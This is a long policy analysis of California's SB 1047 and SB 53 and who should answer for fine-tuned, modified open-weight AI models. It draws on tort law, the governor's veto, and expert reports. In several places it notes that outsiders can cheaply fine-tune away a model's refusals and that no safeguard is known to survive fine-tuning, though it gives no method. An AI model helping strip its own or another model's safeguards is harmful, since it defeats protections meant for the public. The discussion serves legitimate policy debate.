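Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill defined "reasonable assurance", the standard before August, only by what it did not mean. Mozilla and its co-signatories asked the legislature to define the term more precisely, and doubted that anyone acting in good faith could name tests sufficient to give such assurance about derivatives. Meta wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of testing the bill contemplated.

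The change to "reasonable care" in August did not satisfy Brooks. He argued that a jury would decide what "reasonable" and "appropriate" meant, and only at trial, and that few developers, if any, would release open models under those conditions. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had made a similar prediction in a letter of 7 August, which the committee's Democrats published. As evidence, she mentioned that Meta had recently kept some advanced models out of Europe because of European rules.

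Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that a legislature waiting for complete standards will never act. He also mentioned draft guidance on misuse from NIST, the federal standards institute. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply to a letter from House Democrats, adds that the bill would not have required developers to follow NIST's guidance. That made the bill more flexible, but it also meant that developers could follow the guidance and still lose in court.

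Mowshowitz defended the vagueness by comparing it with the alternatives. The state could make developers pay for any harm regardless of how careful they had been, give them a fixed checklist, or test models itself before release. He thought, probably correctly, that developers would like all of these less.

Vague standards are nevertheless harder on developers who publish weights. A company that hosts its model can correct a misjudgement later, but publishing weights is irreversible, and a jury may judge that decision years later, knowing how things turned out. Much of the benefit of publication also goes to other people, while the developer keeps the liability. A cautious legal department would therefore block some releases that a court would have found reasonable. It is hard to guess how many, and the critics who expected nearly all open releases to stop had little evidence.

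### What the August text changed

The following table matches the main critics with the text they were discussing.

| Critics | Text they addressed | Changes that met their objections | Objections that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Version with the "hazardous capability" rule, before 20 June | The legislature dropped the rule in June | Developers still had duties concerning misuse by others |
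| Howard | April text, then the proposed 25 percent rule | A fixed threshold and a cost floor replaced the percentage | The bill still regulated release as well as deployment |
| Meta | A version from June or later, before the August amendments | Reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance | Accepted safety benchmarks were still lacking |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Text before the August amendments | The legislature added the $10 million floor and removed the perjury penalties and the Frontier Model Division | "Reasonable" remained open to interpretation |
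| Li | Text before the August amendments | The shutdown rule clearly excluded copies outside the developer's control | The original developer could be liable along with the misuser |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Text before the August amendments | Tests of derivatives no longer had to provide assurance | The state did not have to raise the thresholds if models proved safe |
| Brooks | August text | None | Attribution and the uncertainty of jury trials |

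Andreessen Horowitz was right about the missing cost floor, but its letter also misread the bill. The firm claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but only very large fine-tuning runs made someone a developer. It also said three existing models were above the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, but it counted all the computing used to train them, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning.

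Some opponents kept raising objections that the amendments had already addressed. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, acknowledged that the changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers. But he still said it was difficult to ensure that an "off switch" works on code that other people have changed, although the final text did not require developers to do so. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to the governor, focused on the thresholds.

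The amendments left the original developer responsible for cheap modifications to a covered model, which was the point the two sides disagreed on in principle.

### Control before and after release

The open-source argument can be stated as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. A developer does not control the copies of its model that other people have downloaded.
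3. Therefore, the developer is not responsible for what those copies do.

The second premise is true. A developer cannot update, monitor or switch off a model on a stranger's computer.

The first premise is plausible only if it includes earlier control. Somebody who pushes a boulder down a hill towards a village has no control over it when it hits a house, but is still responsible for the damage. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to a choice the person did control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used it in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) to explain why a drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still to blame for a crash. Developers likewise control the decision to publish a model.

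In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas pointed out that tracing depends on what the person could reasonably have foreseen when making the earlier choice, and that people often could not have foreseen the result. This limit would protect a developer whose model became dangerous through a technique that nobody had imagined when the developer published the weights, but not one who knew that an outsider could remove the refusals for $200. The claim that fine-tuning has no known defence therefore weakens the case for excusing developers, because it makes the removal of safeguards one of the easiest modifications to foresee.

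The boulder differs from a published model in an important way because no other person decides where it goes. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people usually treat another person's free and deliberate act as breaking the causal chain. On that view, the attacker causes the deaths and the developer merely provides an opportunity. But Hart and Honoré also recognised that a person can be responsible for carelessly providing an opportunity that others commonly exploit, for example by leaving someone else's house unlocked.

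A better first premise would be that people are responsible for the foreseeable results of choices they control, including some harmful choices by others. This supports a much narrower conclusion. The developer isn't responsible for failing to shut down or secure a stranger's copy, because it has no choice to make there, but it can still be responsible for publishing a model without finding out what people could easily turn it into. The final text of SB 1047 divided the duties roughly this way.

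SB 1047 did not always assign duties to whoever made the more important choice. Someone who adds dangerous knowledge that the original model lacked makes a more important choice than the original developer, but below the fine-tuning threshold the bill still left nearly all the duties with the original developer.

### Modified products in negligence and product liability law

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (1 July 2024) argued that existing liability was broader than the liability in the bill. Under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer. The bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models.

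Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited. Software developers usually have contracts with their users, and California courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, deferring to the contract instead. That rule would have done little to protect the original developer after the kind of attack at issue here, because people killed or injured by a stranger's modified model have no contract with that developer and their losses are not purely financial.

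The harder question is whether a developer owes a duty to people attacked by someone else. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Another person's wrongdoing does not always end that responsibility. According to section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless person remains liable if the risk of the other person's act, even a criminal one, is what made the conduct careless.

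In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because it should have expected contestants to drive recklessly.

A company that publishes weights does not encourage an attack in the way the station encouraged a race, and courts are generally more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime. Under *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California courts deciding whether to recognise an exception to the general duty of care consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct was connected with it, and what burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community. A developer could argue that such a duty would deprive researchers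 and small companies of useful models. Wiener acknowledged in May that this area of the law was unsettled.

Product liability law deals with modification more directly, though courts have disagreed about it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, because the machine was safe when it left the manufacturer. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the safety guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable modification.

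California's standard jury instructions are less favourable to manufacturers. A manufacturer that blames a later modification must prove that the modification was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. By that standard, a developer would have a weak defence if someone removed its model's refusals. Car manufacturers do not answer for every accident in a modified car, but a modification does not automatically excuse them. Midha's comparison with modified cars was therefore misleading about car law as well as the bill.

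It was unclear, however, whether these rules applied to AI models. Product liability developed around physical goods sold by businesses, and a court might not treat a free download the same way. Many of the cases also involve accidents, and legislatures have sometimes protected manufacturers from liability when their products are used in crimes. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim against the maker of guns used in a mass shooting, relying on a state law that the legislature repealed the following year.

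Existing law therefore gave open-source developers less protection than they often assumed, but it did not clearly impose the duty that Wiener described. SB 1047 would have settled part of the question by stating that the original developer had to consider derivatives. Mowshowitz believed that developers already had this duty, and argued that the bill could hardly threaten a company's business model unless the company was already negligent. This underestimates how much companies change their behavior when a doubtful rule becomes a clear one that the Attorney General can enforce.

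### A duty of care or a ban

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, an early letter against the bill that used its original February title, describes the bill as gradually "phasing out" open-source AI near the frontier. The supporters' Q&A on an earlier draft, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, states that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities. It does not explain what happens if the model has them.

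Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer could have published a model that could not help much with an attack even after testers had removed its refusals and tried to improve it. Wiener thought in May that frontier models might never develop dangerous capabilities, in which case the bill would have required little beyond testing. A developer would also have had a good argument for releasing a dangerous model if an attacker could do the same harm with other published models.

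But if the modified model was far more dangerous than anything else available, and no safeguard would survive fine-tuning, the developer could comply only by withholding the weights, so the duty of care would in effect have banned their release. Mowshowitz accepted this. He wrote that a developer in this position should not publish until it had solved the problem, and that if the rule affected open models more, that was because they were more dangerous.

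Ordinary negligence law can also require people not to do something. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. When the only effective precaution is to withhold a model, B includes the benefits people would have gained from its publication.

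Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $500 million more in benefits than offering the model only as a hosted service, but a modified copy might help someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss from the attack would be $100 billion. If publication adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the attack, the expected loss is $100 million, and publishing is reasonable. If it adds a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the developer should withhold the weights. The answer changes at 1 in 200, and no existing test of a model can measure the chance of an attack that precisely.

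The bill did not specify whether courts should count the public benefits of open weights, and none of its four factors for judging reasonable care mentioned them. Mowshowitz wrote that reasonable care always balances costs and benefits. If courts had agreed, open-source developers could have defended a release by showing its benefits. A sentence in the bill telling courts to count those benefits might have reassured developers more than the advisory seats it gave them.

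Withholding weights would also have harmed some developers more than others. A company such as OpenAI could keep selling access to a dangerous model while it looked for better safeguards. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, but pointed out in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models. Such a coalition may have no paying customers and no means of running a large service, so if it could not publish the weights, hardly anyone outside it could use the model.

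## The veto and the policy work that followed, September 2024 to June 2025

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed SB 1047 on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Fortune (2024). That sounds like the open-source developers' complaint, but in his reported remarks he did not name the provision that would have this effect. It was most likely the duty to consider other people's modified copies, since the August amendments had already limited the shutdown rule to copies a developer controlled.

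His other remarks that day were about the whole industry. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that he feared that signing the wrong bills over several years could hurt California's competitiveness. He had not yet decided whether to sign SB 1047. In an interview that month, he described it as the kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

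### The reasons Newsom gave

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-source developers, derivatives, fine-tuning, reasonable care or the shutdown rule. He came closest to addressing who should answer for a misused model when he called for "severe consequences for bad actors", which could mean attackers, careless developers or both.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and thought a California-only law might be justified. But he objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them rather than by their "actual risks", and that it ignored how people deployed them. He also wanted any law to rest on an empirical study of where the technology was heading.

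Andrew Ng, who had compared AI models to electric motors, wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and added that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. The veto spared open-source developers the duties they had fought. But Newsom had not endorsed their argument in his veto message, so he could have signed a later bill with duties for modified models without contradicting that message.

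Newsom was right that the bill ignored deployment. The developer of a covered model would have had the same duties whether its customers used the model to run a power station or to answer questions about phone bills. But if the duties depended on deployment, most of those for an open-weight model would fall on the people who download it, because they decide how to use it. The same is true of Howard's proposal to regulate deployed systems.

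A law based on deployment would also address different harms. Newsom's examples of risky deployment were high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data, which suggest hospitals, lenders and electricity grids more than an attacker with a modified copy of a model. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought that rules about uses would not prevent catastrophes, and warned open-source developers that such rules might be worse for them than SB 1047. He expected legislators to target open models once people saw them being used to break the rules.

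### "Smaller, specialized models"

Newsom's veto message warned that "smaller, specialized models" might become as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. This is the part of the message most relevant to fine-tuning, which is one of the main ways to make a specialized model, so it matters which fine-tuned models fit his warning.

If someone fine-tuned a small open-weight model to find weaknesses in industrial control systems, SB 1047 would have applied to neither the original nor the result, because the original was not a covered model. It also would not have applied to a small biology model trained from scratch. Newsom had identified a real gap in these cases, and DeepSeek's small distilled models, published four months after the veto, gave his point some support.

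But a specialised model can also be a cheap modification of a very large one. The bill would have required the original developer to consider such versions before release, so the gap in its coverage was much smaller than Newsom implied when he wrote that it focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models".

The implications of Newsom's warning depend on what one thinks was wrong with the bill. One reading favours the original developers. If size is a poor guide to danger, perhaps the state should stop singling out the companies that train the largest models. And if specialisation creates the danger, the person who specialises a model seems a better target than the company that trained the original.

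The opposite reading is that the law should have covered more models. If small fine-tuned models can be as dangerous as frontier models, a law based on actual risk would have to cover them and the thousands of individuals and small companies that make them. In September, Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on largely the same people. The Office of the Governor of California (2024) encouraged this reading in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, criticizing the bill for falling short of "a flexible, comprehensive solution". JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) contains both readings, since its first sentence reports that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad".

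Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom wanted a broader bill, and thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto one. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said there are good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for start-ups. He also quotes Michael Cohen, who said Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough, or signed it and extended it to smaller models later.

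Newsom could consistently object that SB 1047 was both too broad and too narrow. It might have burdened the developer of a huge but harmless chatbot while ignoring a small model that was good at designing toxins. But the omission of small models was a reason to expand the bill, and it does little to explain why California was better off with no rule for large ones. Given what he said in September, worry about the industry probably mattered more in his decision to veto.

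### The Working Group on thresholds

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state design better guardrails. They were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill in August. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished the report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill.

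Bommasani and colleagues took a broader view of evidence than Newsom seemed to want. He had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, but they argued that sound evidence includes prediction as well as observed harm. For example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The group also thought the evidence of weapons risks had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A developer that published the weights of a similar model could not have relied on such safeguards.

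They mostly agreed with him on thresholds. They concluded that a law should not use training computation alone, and that it may work best as an "initial filter" to find developers who deserve a closer look. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Models increasingly gain ability by using more computing when they answer questions, which a count of training operations does not include. Distillation and training on synthetic data also make the computing harder to count. The count also does not measure how a developer distributes its model or how many people use it.

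Still, they did not want to discard the measure, because developers can estimate it before training and data centre operators may be able to check it. (They describe SB 1047 as having used a threshold of $100 million, leaving out the 10^26 operations that it also required.)

Bommasani and colleagues set out four kinds of threshold and recommended choosing among them according to the purpose of the law. They didn't apply the thresholds to modified models. The last column below does so for a hypothetical case in which one person removes a frontier model's refusals for $200.

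| What the threshold measures | Example | Would it catch the modified model? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | No, because one person made it |
| The cost of development | Computing used in training | No, unless the law counts the original training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Yes, if somebody tests it |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | Only if it becomes popular |

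Only the model's test score measures the danger directly. It is also the hardest measure to use, because nobody can test a modified model until it exists, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. An attacker will not run the test, which is a reason to have the original developer account for modifications in its testing before release, as SB 1047 would have required.

A different problem with counting users is that the developer of an open model may not know how widely people use it, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested that sites that host models could instead publish regular reports on downloads or queries. SB 1047 had given duties to developers and to operators of large computing clusters, but not to these sites. Such reports would show which open-weight models matter most to the economy, but would not reveal a single dangerous copy on a private server.

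### What the Working Group left open

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that open-weight models benefit innovation, competition, privacy and science but may be easier to misuse. Outside researchers can inspect published weights closely, and developers of open-weight models have on average been more transparent about how they build their models. The group also recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Wiener had tried to do much the same by excluding harms that came from public information.

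The group's main statement on modified models is a two-sentence footnote. In it, the group suggests that policymakers "may want to differentiate" between the duties of the initial developer and those of someone who later modifies the model, and calls the treatment of derivatives essential to keeping regulation proportionate, but does not suggest how to divide the duties. The group raised the subject only after the March draft. In its summary of the public comments, it listed the governance of open and closed models as outside its scope, although many people had written in about it.

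The omission is strange, since much of the fight over SB 1047 had been about this question, but it was also convenient, because a legislature can require a company to publish its safety practices without deciding whether the company should be responsible for a copy that someone else has fine-tuned. The group's eight principles favour transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and reports of harmful incidents, but none proposes a duty of care. SB 53 largely enacted this advice later that year.

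### Three ways to regulate modified models

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a reviewer of the Working Group's draft, had just co-written a much fuller treatment of the question. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues compared three ways to treat people who modify other companies' models. They wrote for the EU and the UK and assumed that original developers would already face some regulation, but little of their reasoning depends on European law.

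The most direct approach is to put duties on the modifiers. The duties could be light, such as registering with a regulator or updating the model's documentation, or they could extend to testing the modified model and replacing any safeguards the modifier removed. A regulator could then act against the person who made the dangerous change, and well-meaning modifiers would know what the law required of them. Even if registration were the only duty, regulators would know who the modifiers are and what they do.

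Regulating people who modify models is difficult because there are so many of them. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which appeared to be modified versions of others. Small companies would find compliance expensive, some modifiers would ignore the rules, and there might not be enough specialists to examine every safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use). Modifiers also may not know enough about the original model to judge how their changes affected it. Williams and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge might be less of a problem for people who hold the weights than for customers of a fine-tuning service.

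They took an example from aviation. A company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft must get a supplemental certificate by showing that the change is safe in combination with the original design. Minor changes get lighter treatment. This approach is attractive for large companies that fine-tune in the open, but fine-tuned models, unlike aircraft, are numerous, inexpensive and easy to hide.

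The second approach places no duties on those who modify a model and instead requires the original developer to guard against the risks of modification. Developers could test for dangerous modifications, allow a safety margin for likely ones, screen customers, monitor fine-tuning and cut off anyone who abuses it. They could also cap fine-tuning, for instance at 10 percent of the computing used to train the original model. Several companies already take some of these measures, and the approach keeps the number of regulated companies small.

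On the other hand, the regulator may have no power over a modifier who does something dangerous. A company might even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning the law forbids the parent to do. Original developers might respond by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations for long periods, and they still could not foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues conceded that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. Of those listed here, only testing and safety margins would work if the developer did not host the model.

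The third approach is to pass no new rules about modification. Governments could issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law applies to modifiers. Guidance is quick, lets a government try out a requirement before making it compulsory, and may influence what courts later regard as reasonable care. Tort law can deal with risks that legislators didn't foresee, and it imposes costs only when somebody has been harmed. But many modifiers would never read the guidance, and injured people would struggle to prove what a developer did wrong when the developer holds most of the information. Courts also develop this law slowly, and compensation does little to remedy a catastrophe.

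### A test based on what the modifier did

Williams and colleagues recommended that governments issue voluntary guidance at once. They said any regulation of original developers should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models, and to add safeguards where feasible. They also recommended that governments then watch for harm from modified models, and be ready to regulate a small group of modifiers if these measures prove insufficient.

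They sketched how a law might pick out that group:

1. The original model must itself be regulated. If it isn't, the modifier has no duties.
2. A modifier who knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards is covered.
3. Any other modifier is covered if they have reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk, for example because the original developer warned against it, because the model became much better at tasks used in a dangerous field, or because the modification took a great deal of computing.

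A covered modifier would have to register, then show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new precautions had dealt with the risk. A modifier could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without its safeguards.

This approach would have treated modifiers very differently from SB 1047. It would have covered someone who strips a frontier model's refusals for $200 and posts the result, because cost is irrelevant to the second step. It would also have covered a company that spends $9 million fine-tuning such a model on weapons research, while SB 1047 would have placed no duties on that company. It would probably not have covered a firm that weakens the refusals by accident while training a customer service bot, unless the firm had been warned. The amount of computing used is only one of several warning signs. Williams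 and colleagues suggested that the cutoff for this sign might start at 10 percent of the threshold for regulating original models. If that threshold were 10^26 operations, the cutoff would be 10^25, a third of the number in SB 1047.

The original developer would keep its responsibilities in all these cases. In that respect the proposal is much closer to SB 1047 than to anything Newsom or the Working Group suggested. It mainly adds the duties for small-scale modifiers that Mozilla and its co-signatories had a good argument for in 2024.

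Criminals would not register. The rule would be more useful against people who openly publish models with the safeguards removed, because a regulator could act against them before anyone misused a copy.

The advice to wait is harder to defend. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that a modification was the cause, and they wanted more evidence before regulating modifiers. Waiting is sensible for fraud or fake pornography, where harm builds up over many cases, but less so for biological weapons, where the first clear case might be catastrophic.

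Their first step also excludes the models Newsom warned about. A small unregulated model could become dangerous through fine-tuning, and neither its developer nor the modifier would have any duties under the test. Williams and colleagues accepted that this could happen in theory, but kept the limit because they wanted duties on modifiers to reinforce the rules for frontier models without extending regulation to models that would otherwise be unregulated.

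## SB 53 and modified models, 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 29 to 8. The law took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sets no minimum training cost. The most demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency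 report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents.

SB 1047 put modified copies in a separate category and attached duties to them. SB 53 does not contain the word "derivative", and whether anyone has duties for a modified copy under it depends on general definitions, some of which are ambiguous.

### What became of SB 1047's duties

The following table takes the original developer's main duties concerning modified models under SB 1047 and gives the nearest equivalent in SB 53.

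| SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk | Large frontier developers describe how they assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not mention tests of modified versions |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against harm from derivatives | Large frontier developers describe their safeguards and apply them as described |
| Take reasonable care to make a derivative's actions traceable | None |
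| Withhold a model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk | None, though large frontier developers describe how they review risks before deployment |
| Be able to shut down the copies they controlled | None |
| Protect the model and the derivatives they controlled from unsafe modification | Large frontier developers describe how they secure unreleased weights |
| Report incidents affecting the model or the derivatives they controlled within 72 hours | All frontier developers report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
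| File an annual statement of compliance | Large frontier developers review their frameworks every year |

SB 1047 would also have made a developer who fine-tuned someone else's model responsible for the result as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

A large frontier developer must follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. This could happen if, for example, the developer writes that it always removes a model's refusals and tests the result before publishing the weights, then skips the test. But the duty doesn't cover tests the developer never promised, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

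SB 53 contains no general duty of care. The closest it comes is a legislative finding that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which may help a court interpret the rest of the law but imposes no duty itself. The law leaves duties under other laws in place, so a person injured by a modified model can still sue the original developer for negligence, with the same uncertain prospects as before. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the July 2025 draft, explained that companies could be fined for failing to be transparent but would be "no more liable" for a catastrophe than they already were.

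The legislature also narrowed the harms that count. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July draft had covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal group removes a model's refusals and uses it to help attack a water system, the attack falls outside this part of the definition, regardless of the number of deaths. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still counts when a human directs the work.

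### The clauses that still concern modification

To "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights is deployment. Deployment matters beyond the transparency report because catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that a developer's deployment of a model will materially contribute to mass harm. If a developer can foresee that someone will fine-tune its published weights into an expert guide to making nerve agents, that possibility can be a catastrophic risk of the developer's own deployment.

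SB 53 requires a frontier model to be "designed for generality of output", and a copy that has only lost its refusals is as general as the original. A company's lawyers might argue that a copy fine-tuned only for weapons work no longer meets this requirement, and that the law doesn't cover harm it causes because the harm has to come from "a frontier model". But it would be strange if making a model more dangerous took it outside the law, and the legislature asked courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes.

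A large frontier developer that publishes weights should therefore consider outside fine-tuning when it assesses catastrophic risk. But the risk of modification by outsiders is not among the ten topics the law lists for a framework. SB 1047 had required developers to describe in detail how their tests dealt with post-training modification. Under SB 53, a company could cover the subject in a vague sentence, and the Attorney General would have trouble proving the framework inadequate.

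SB 53's definition of deployment excludes giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give its weights to outside testers, have them try hostile fine-tuning, and learn the results before it must publish a transparency report.

Frontier developers must issue another report when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The law does not define "substantially". A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it more or less sets its own standard. A smaller frontier developer has no framework and must interpret the word itself. Its report only has to include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

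The security clause is narrower than its equivalent in SB 1047. A framework must cover how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. This includes the weights of a deployed model that customers can use only through the developer's service. The clause no longer applies once the developer publishes the weights.

Unauthorised modification of weights is also a "critical safety incident", but only if it results in at least one death or bodily injury. If a stranger removes a model's refusals and posts the result, nobody has to report it unless someone is hurt.

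It is unclear when modifying published weights is "unauthorized". If the licence lets anyone change the model for any purpose, modification is probably never unauthorized. If the licence forbids fine-tuning for weapons or crime, a criminal who fine-tunes the model for either has arguably made an unauthorized modification, and the developer would have to report a resulting death once it discovered the incident. On this reading, the water system attack would be reportable even though it is not a catastrophic risk. A developer with a strict licence would then have more to report than one with a permissive licence, which is odd, though the burden would not be large.

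### What changed between July and September 2025

The July draft dealt with open-weight models more explicitly. It required a developer to describe how it would monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, but only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed also requiring developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled.

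SB 1047 had required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, while the committee now asked them only to disclose whether they could. The committee explained that open-weight models were not under the developer's control and could not be fully shut down "under any circumstance", so the disclosure would apply only to developers that kept control. This is true of downloaded copies, but a company that publishes its weights often also runs the same model on its own computers and can switch that service off. The proposed wording allowed for this by referring to copies the developer owned and controlled.

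The 5 September version no longer contained the proposed disclosure or the phrase about control. It required frameworks to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", without further detail. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes the amendments as a whole to opponents' concerns and mentions simpler disclosure requirements, but does not discuss the shutdown disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown mandate among the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, and says critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

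Removing the phrase about control had a small and probably unintended effect. Under the July version, a developer could have left downloaded copies out of its plan for incidents. The enacted clause has no such exception, so a framework should also cover incidents involving published models. The developer can comply by describing what it would do, which might be to warn users, notify the authorities and withdraw its own download page.

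Other changes mattered more for modified models. The July draft treated any unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The committee's July amendments would also have made developers publish their reasons for deploying each model and report the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds. If a developer applied those thresholds to versions it had fine-tuned in testing, the state might have learned of a dangerous result before the weights were public. None of these provisions became law. A company can publish a summary of its risk assessments without explaining why it thought releasing the weights was acceptable.

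The September amendments also exempted models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from the main duties, even when a frontier developer makes them. This is a significant gap for open-weight models, which are often smaller than the models companies host. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8×10^25 operations, would be exempt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would almost certainly be exempt too, because training it took about 2.1 million GPU-hours, a fifteenth of Meta's total for the Llama model. The July draft would have covered every foundation model a large developer deployed, unless the developer explained why a model could not pose a material catastrophic risk. The enacted law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

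### Whose computing counts

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Without this rule, a company could use 9×10^25 operations in its original run and 3×10^25 in fine-tuning, then claim that neither stage passed the threshold. The rule adds the two stages for a total of 1.2×10^26, so the company is a frontier developer.

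The July draft counted later modifications without specifying who made them, so an outsider's fine-tuning might have pushed the original developer over the threshold without its knowledge. The words "the developer applies" in the enacted law prevent this, or at least make it much harder to argue that the outsider's fine-tuning counts toward the original developer's threshold. But they leave unclear how the law treats the outsider, who is also, in a sense, a developer and has applied fine-tuning to a preceding model.

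Suppose the company that did the original 9×10^25 operations publishes the weights, and a separate company adds the 3×10^25. The law could be read as counting only the computing each company used, in which case neither exceeds 10^26 operations and neither is a frontier developer. It could also be read as counting all the computing that went into the finished model. The second company would then be the developer of a model with 1.2×10^26 operations and would have to publish a transparency report for it.

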